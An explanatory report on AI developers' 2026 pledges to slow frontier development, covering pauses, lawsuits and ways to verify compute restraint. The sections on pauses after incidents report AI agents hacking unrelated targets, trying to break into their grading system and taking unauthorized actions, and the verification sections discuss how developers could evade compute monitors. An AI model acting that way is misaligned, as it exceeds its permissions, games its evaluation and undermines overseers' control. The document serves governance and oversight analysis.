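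| October 2024 | Anthropic widens its exception | Amazon invests another $4 billion the next month |
| October 2025 | OpenAI removes the cap | OpenAI agrees to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Anthropic had raised $30 billion 12 days earlier, and in October had arranged to use up to a million Google AI chips |

OpenAI's change is directly linked to its fundraising, because its investors' terms included ending the cap. For Anthropic, the timing is weak evidence of such a link. The company raised money so often that almost any policy change would have come close to a funding round, and Karnofsky had started work on the new policy a year before the company received the $30 billion.

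The sums still made a pause harder to afford. Anthropic could have kept serving customers with its existing models, as it planned to in 2023, but it would have had to keep paying for chips it had ordered for training while competitors released better models. Investors do not seem to have punished it for dropping the promise. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), at almost $1 trillion by early June. Its rapid growth no doubt explains most of that increase, but any penalty hidden by that growth was too small to have made the company keep its promise.

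### The conditional offer of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the possibility that AI systems would soon design their own successors. The company said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

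Some headlines made this sound like a call for an immediate pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* more accurately described it as a message that the leading companies should be ready to slow down. Gizmodo's *Anthropic (Sorta) Calls for Pause on AI Development* pointed to the hedged wording and suggested that Anthropic had its future shareholders in mind, since it would be legally obliged to do what was best for them. That overstates the obligation, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh its mission against profit. Gizmodo was right about the wording, though. Anthropic forecast its own behaviour, so it could decline to pause without breaking a promise.

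The offer also does not fit well with the reasons Karnofsky gave in February. He thought some companies close to the frontier would treat another company's pause as an opportunity, so he did not see the race as a coordination problem. If that is still true, those companies will not accept Anthropic's offer, and Anthropic gives up nothing by making it. The offer matters only if those companies would prefer a joint pause to winning, or if governments force them to join one.

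Anthropic acknowledged that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It repeated that a lone pause "accomplishes much less", because it would mainly change who was in the lead. It also wrote that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. It proposed no answers, but said that its research institute would help develop ways for companies to check on one another.

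## The AI slowdown of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their most important training runs, mostly for a few weeks at a time. Both are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable AI models. They called this "pacing", meaning deliberately slowing the rate at which more capable models appear. Their main rivals endorsed the idea, but no developer appears to have bought less computing power as a result.

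The pauses came at different stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Reason given | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | A hacking incident and a new model's hacking ability | Smaller training runs |
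| OpenAI, from August | Its largest planned RL run | No end date given | The same | Smaller runs to test safeguards |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier RL tasks and some hacking tests | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Three incidents disclosed in July | Other training |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited internet access | Service to customers |
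| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to raise safety standards, with no incident | Sale of current models |

Every row is based on the company's own account. Employees would have known if an account was false, and some outside evaluators might have, but rivals had no way to check.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI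 and Meta AI.

The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that such arrangements might be necessary. This was useful because restraint may never begin if each side assumes the other wants to race.

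Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the "need" for a slower pace with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, when Anthropic made its conditional offer to slow down, OpenAI had stressed that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Inquirer, 2026).

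### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI's first pauses followed an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A swarm of agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let this work resume piece by piece.

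On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI defines this level to include models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as required by its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In this case a developer's written policy did lead to a slowdown, although OpenAI itself judged when the policy's condition applied and when its safeguards were sufficient.

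The slowdown did not keep Astra off the market for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), dated 11 September, five weeks after the warning, mentions the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is the fullest account of that month's pauses. It describes the two-week RL pause in the past tense and says the largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. The company said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

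OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A job that once needed 100 chips would need 120, or would run about a sixth slower on the same chips. In Quek's terms, this extra computing is an installment cost.

Anthropic revealed on 1 September that it had also paused some of its work after its models took unauthorized actions on outside systems during tests earlier in the year. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped its riskier RL environments for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Those teams had to meet set security criteria before the engineers could return to their old jobs. Most of the RL had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed this.

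Rivals therefore learned of these pauses when they were largely over, too late to match them. Independent organisations investigated the incidents, and Anthropic arranged for one of them, METR, to review its own incidents. But investigating what went wrong does not confirm that a training run has stopped. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they welcomed the pauses and new controls, and that more was needed.

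OpenAI's autumn pause was broader, covering both training and testing of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes OpenAI had made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes make it easier for OpenAI to stop but do not commit it to doing so.

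### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down in making models more capable, because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety.

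Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Developers would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic bound itself only to the first step. Amodei also made clear that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

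*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that endorsements came quickly. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 pm. At 7 pm Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the direction was correct but that the details "need working through".

None of the four men said how much slower his company would go, from what starting point or until when, and a rival would have needed those details. The only observable promise was to give evaluators access, which Altman said OpenAI would also do. Neither Google nor SpaceXAI appears to have paused afterward.

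A promise to slow down is especially hard to judge when the work is speeding up by itself. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This does not prove Amodei insincere, because he had written that progress would still seem fast, and a company can go faster than last year but slower than it could. But outsiders can measure only the actual pace, so almost any speed is consistent with a promise to go slower than the company could.

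### Anthropic postpones a model

On 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic came closest to doing so on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. The main step was delaying its next model to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

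Anthropic made other sacrifices besides the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. If Anthropic finished a new model every three months, it would lose at most two weeks in every 13 to that rule.

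StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also put American developers' lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If the pause delays the finished model by the full six weeks, Anthropic would give up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

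Anthropic's promise may not be a credible commitment to restraint, because it promised only to start training later and set no limit on how much computing power it would use afterwards. Suppose the model needs 90 days on 100,000 chips. If Anthropic starts 42 days late but uses about 188,000 chips, it could in theory finish on the original date. In practice, training does not divide so neatly among chips, and Anthropic may have no such plan.

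In the meantime, the chips reserved for pretraining could also be used to serve customers, run safety experiments or train existing models further with RL. Only the RL training would count as capabilities compute, meaning computing power spent on making models more capable. Outsiders do not know how Anthropic divided the chips among these uses.

The announcement is still more believable than the September endorsements. It concerns a specific training run and month, and hundreds of employees must know whether the run has begun. Outside evaluators had started working inside the company by then. Anthropic had also become a listed company, so its chief executive would risk legal trouble by inventing a delay. But Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to start the run. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, notes that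 the company could extend the delay in January.

No other developer appears to have matched the delay by early December. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposed shared safety standards. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

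### OpenAI stays private and Anthropic lists

OpenAI also held back from raising capital. In an interview released on 12 September, Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 and that, given the safety concerns, "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anyone can check whether a company has listed its shares, so the promise was far easier to verify than a pause in training.

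OpenAI may not have given up much by ruling out a 2026 stock offering. Ma recalls a New York Times report from June that the company was already leaning towards waiting until 2027, largely because of the stock market. Shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had jumped after it raised $85 billion and then fallen sharply. Markets were still unsettled in September. Altman also ruled out only the last three and a half months of the year, when OpenAI might have struggled to complete an offering it had not yet launched.

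OpenAI was not short of private money either. In March it had closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital. Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion of that, but $35 billion of its investment reportedly depended on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI. Waiting could therefore delay part of the promised money.

Altman's better argument was that staying private would protect OpenAI's freedom to hold back later. He said the company needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest. On this view, the pressure OpenAI avoided by postponing matters more than the money it went without.

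Anthropic did not postpone its own listing. It had filed confidential papers on 1 June, according to a timeline in The Next Web. When OpenAI postponed, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) wrote in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that this put the ball "squarely" in Amodei's court. Anthropic made its stock market debut on 19 November, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It announced the training delay 11 days later. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for waiting, its restraint did not limit the capital available to its closest rival.

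Investors do not seem to have feared that pacing would ruin Anthropic's business. They may have approved of the caution, or they may have expected it to cost very little. But The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the September pledges had worried some startups that buy the companies' models.

### New models and more data centres

The companies kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 within a week of its June offer. Meta released its most capable models in October. In November, OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Customers and rivals therefore had little reason to notice a slowdown. The pauses may still have been real, since a company can keep selling and refining models while it holds back the next generation.

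Spending on data centres grew faster than before. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of the computing power that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Some of the spending is unrelated to AI, and companies had committed much of it before the pledges. But there is no sign that any frontier developer cancelled an order, let a reservation lapse or delayed a data centre for the sake of pacing.

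A developer can sincerely slow its training and still want more chips. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It could have used any chips freed by pausing a training run. But chips bought to serve customers can also train models, so each month that capacity grows, it becomes easier for a developer to abandon its restraint quickly.

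### Delays for other reasons

The suspension of Pro subscriptions came in the same week that Altman told employees he was considering a slower pace. A customer might reasonably have thought the two were part of the same slowdown, but the suspension was caused by a shortage rather than a policy of slowing down.

Training delays are even more ambiguous, because developers often miss their own deadlines. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, then its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Musk had promised xAI's Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but it slipped into 2026 while the company was still building up the data centre meant to train it. Neither company was deliberately holding back, but from outside each delay looked much like Anthropic's, because all an observer could see was that an expected model had not appeared.

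A company's explanation does not always settle why it delayed a model. In December 2023 Google announced its Gemini models but held back the largest, saying it was still completing safety checks and refining the model. Days earlier, The Information had reported that Google had postponed Gemini's launch events because the model did not reliably handle some non-English questions. Both accounts could be true, but a developer whose model is late or disappointing has an obvious reason to emphasise safety.

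Amodei has offered an earlier delay as evidence of Anthropic's good faith. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. This is more persuasive than an unexplained delay because Anthropic had a finished model it could have sold. To judge a delay in starting a new model, an outsider would need to know whether the developer had the chips, data and working methods to begin on time.

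### Buist v. Anthropic

Within a week of the September pledges, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over them, filing in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct.

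The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The consumers argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead, but do not claim the safety concerns are fake.

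The case has weaknesses that the airline case did not. Passengers suing the airlines could point to years of data on seats, whereas the AI companies' behaviour barely fits a common plan. OpenAI's August pause followed an incident at OpenAI and came before Amodei's essay, and Google and SpaceXAI are not known to have paused. New products also kept appearing, so consumers may find it hard to show what they lost. However, Lehane confirmed that rivals worked together directly, which is better evidence of contact than remarks on an earnings call. The outcome will depend largely on whether the companies discussed how to make models safe or when to train them.

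As with the oil producers, the clearest promises, such as "We will wait six weeks if you do", are the most likely to look like illegal agreements. Anthropic's November delay took the safest legal form, a decision about its own model that did not depend on what anyone else decided.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse" and propose other ways to structure safety talks. No exemption appears to have followed.

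### The objection about China

Sacks and other critics argued that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Berkowitz noted that Chinese developers had not had a similar change of mind. President Donald Trump also objected to the idea, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Amodei accepts part of the objection. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He wants to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. He also argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

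This answers the case against any slowdown, but it leaves room for only a short delay. If the lead is six months, a few delays like Anthropic's would use up most of it unless Chinese developers slowed too. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help them manage an emergency but does not limit what either side builds.

### Whether restraint protects the leaders

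Sacks also complained that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, their pledges would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour. Leading companies could gain from rules that require expensive testing, which weigh more heavily on small companies, and from a joint slowdown, which would let them keep their positions while spending less to compete. Wright reports that critics were asking whether Anthropic's safeguards also served its commercial interests, as some developers accused it of interfering with rival projects.

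Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He cites the delay to Mythos and the decision to turn away companies under Chinese control. Some of his legislative proposals are also unusual for an incumbent. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability for harm.

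The charge fits some of the companies' actions much better than others. When Anthropic delayed its own model, it gave competitors time to catch up and burdened no one else. Mandatory testing might hurt smaller developers, although lawmakers could limit it to the most capable models. An antitrust exemption is the most open to abuse, because the few companies discussing safety could also agree to release products more slowly or charge more for them. Government supervision of the talks would reduce that danger, but the companies would have to persuade an administration that had already called their request moat-digging.

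Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite worry, that Anthropic restrains itself too little. Amodei says that leading the field helps Anthropic pull other companies towards safer practices, but admits that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

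## How restraint in AI compute could be checked

When Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026, outsiders could not tell what it was doing with its chips. A developer that wanted to prove it was holding back compute would have to show how many chips it has, what it is using them for, and that it has no others. Each claim needs its own evidence, because counting the chips in a building does not show what they are computing, and a complete log of their work would not reveal chips in another building.

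The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. Compute is easier to verify than most parts of AI development because it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it.

The hardest part of checking restraint is proving that a developer has no chips beyond those that auditors monitor. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and favours a slowdown.

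### Counting the chips

Checks would naturally start with purchase and supply records, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. Auditors can compare a developer's invoices with its suppliers' deliveries and its contracts to rent machines from cloud companies. Inspectors can then visit the data centres and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest adding security cameras to confirm that no chips leave. They think such inspections could start immediately if governments were willing to admit foreign inspectors.

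Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. But the chips come through a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch.

Electricity use provides a rough cross-check on how much compute a site has. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that including its share of server power and cooling, so a site drawing 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. But newer chips do more work per watt, so a site's power supply sets only a loose limit on its capacity in H100-equivalents.

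Chips could also report their own location. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, and servers at known places would time its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 400 kilometres away if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less. A government could learn roughly where a rival's chips were without entering the building. But anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from a different machine, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

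### Seeing what the chips are doing

A developer could keep a register of every job its chips run and let a verifier check the register's accuracy. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The developer would have to prove only that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run, not that every job was harmless.

A limit on training compute is much harder to verify for a large developer than for a small one. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10^25 operations. *Beyond the Threshold* gives this as the figure the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with systemic risk. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of that size would take about 7 million chip-hours. A developer with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a verifier would have to account for about two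 thirds of them to rule out such a run. A developer with a million chips has 2.16 billion chip-hours in the same period, and the verifier would have to account for 99.7 per cent.

The most direct test of the register is to re-run some of the jobs and see whether the results match. But the verifier would then handle code and data that are among the developer's most valuable secrets. Rival governments would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to reduce the trust required. Inspectors would tap the network connections and re-run work in a guarded environment that released only a report in an agreed format. Each side would rely on repeated calculations and physical monitoring, and would not have to trust any digital component the other side supplied.

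Power measurements could reveal the kind of work a chip is doing without exposing the code. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing to a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, for 23.4 hours. At different times, the GPU was idle, training a model or doing inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the current recorded during idling and inference, so that it would flag any current that looked different.

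The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, the monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 100,000 separately monitored chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

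Scher and Thiergart had doubted that power use could reliably distinguish jobs if a government was trying to fool the monitor. They thought it might work if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them be sure what kind of work each recording showed. Kimpson's experiment supports their concern about the recordings. If the operator secretly trained a model while inspectors were recording permitted work, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it later.

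Cryptography could help verify inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a method by which a company commits to a particular model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests the method could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. It could confirm that customers were getting answers from an approved model, but a proof about one answer does not show what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

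Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts checking that chips do only inference with checking that training stays within a limit. Confirming that no training is happening is arguably easier, and it could support a complete pause. Pacing, as Amodei describes it, allows training to continue more slowly, so it would need the harder check.

Inspectors could also make forbidden work impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on network connections especially promising. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to and from customers but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a big model together. A developer that wanted to break its promise would have to rewire the data centre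 first, which would take time and might be visible.

### Ruling out other chips

Measurements at a known data centre cannot rule out a secret one elsewhere. Supply records help, because they can reveal chips that left the factory but never reached a declared site. Otherwise, the best evidence is likely to come from people, since a large secret project needs engineers, builders and someone to pay for it.

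Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well and to help check almost any claim about AI development. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since the Soviet biological weapons programme went on for years before an insider exposed it.

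| Evidence | What it bears on | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply records | Number of chips, missing chips | Yes, if buyers and sellers open their books |
| Site visits | Number of chips | Yes, with the owner's permission |
| Power use | Rough number of chips, kind of work | Yes for a whole site; experimental for single chips |
| Network monitoring | Kind of work | Not yet against a determined cheat |
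| Signed reports from chips | Location, possibly kind of work | Not until chips resist tampering better |
| Staff interviews | All three claims | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | All three claims, especially hidden chips | Yes, but no one can schedule them |

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that technical verification tools were still not ready to deploy in December 2026. A treaty to stop training immediately would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on.

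A company that invites auditors in can show its restraint more easily, because the auditors can read its records and question its staff. Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

### A proposal for audited disclosures

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen present the most detailed plan so far for auditing how a developer divides its compute. They call the plan's reports Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

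The company would begin by logging everything its chips do. Each entry would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip and who was responsible. For a research job, the company would also record the code and data, the AI agent that started the job, if any, and any jobs or agents that the job itself started. An auditor could follow these links through a chain of experiments that no human had launched directly. For customer requests, the company would record which model answered, how much text it processed and whether the company later trained on that text. It would also keep transcripts unless it had promised the customer not to.

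Next, people and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute used for any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This work includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing training data, training better models and running AI agents that help with any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the category precisely and that many cases are borderline. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

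The company would then weight the chip-hours by type of chip, for example by converting them to H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer does its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 800,000 H100s. If each new chip counts as two H100s, research takes 20 per cent of the total. If each counts as 1.4, the same research takes just under 15 per cent. Dean and Larsen would therefore make companies publish their conversion rates.

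Companies might publish a report every two weeks. Besides the compute split, each report would explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random, with bigger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Chief executives and boards would then have a strong reason to check the figures themselves.

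Finally, an outside auditor would verify the report. Lifland argues that the auditor must check the total stock of chips as well as the split, because a developer could report accurate percentages for the chips the auditor knows about and use the rest differently.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the reports with an invented company before and after it slows down:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
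| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer requests that the company also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer requests | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Training on customers' conversations makes models more capable, so it counts as capabilities work. With it included, the share of the company's chips used for capabilities falls from 66 per cent to 20 per cent after the change. The company keeps all its chips but moves nearly half of them to work that brings in revenue or reduces risk, so this kind of restraint could cost a developer much less than leaving its chips switched off.

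### What a 15 per cent cap would achieve

Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for the point at which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that progress accelerates sharply. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think that a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to negotiate something more durable.

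The cap is a percentage, so the amount of research compute it allows would grow as a developer bought more chips. Cutting research from 66 per cent of total compute to 15 per cent would reduce research compute to less than a quarter of its previous amount, but the developer would regain that amount if its total compute grew to 4.4 times its original level. That might take only a few years if data-centre spending kept rising as fast as it did in 2026. A promise to stay below 15 per cent would restrain research for longer if the developer also limited its total compute, or if the percentage fell as the total rose.

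Even so, a cap on research might slow progress much more than postponing a single training run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's model puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait and apply the improvements when training begins. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had kept its promise exactly without learning much about how far it had slowed down.

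Developers could also wait a set period before using a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay AI that can match the best human researchers by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry would delay it by about two months. Both estimates are the middle of a wide range.

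elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. Auditors would need to know what the chips were doing in either case. To enforce a waiting period, they would have to confirm that no one was using the new model for research on any of the company's machines, or through the version it sells to customers.

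These estimates all come from people working on the AI Futures Project's proposals, so they should not count as independent confirmation of one another. The claim that a delayed run matters less if research continues is easy to accept without the model, but the exact number of days or months depends on the model.

### What a 6 per cent error could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure would be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, because a developer under a cap would have a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant pressure to cheat. No one has tested that figure in a real audit.

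For a developer with one million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent of all its compute is 60,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, in 90 days they would perform

60,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, says that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. The hidden chips could perform more than nine times as many. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at around 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish such figures, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. If the same developer openly devoted 64 per cent of its chips to one run for 90 days, it would perform about 2 × 10^27 operations, nearly 11 times as many as the hidden chips. A model trained in secret would therefore probably fall short of the frontier, although better methods would make it far more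 capable than GPT-4.

The error would also weaken the cap. A developer that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more research compute than the cap allows. If it reported 64 per cent, the same six-point error would hide less than a tenth of the reported amount. Auditors therefore have to be more accurate when a developer commits to a lower cap.

All this assumes the error is 6 per cent of the company's total compute. If it were 6 per cent of the capped research share, a company reporting 15 per cent could hide only about 9,000 chips. In a real disclosure, the company would have to state which of the two the error is measured against.

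### Weak points of a compute cap

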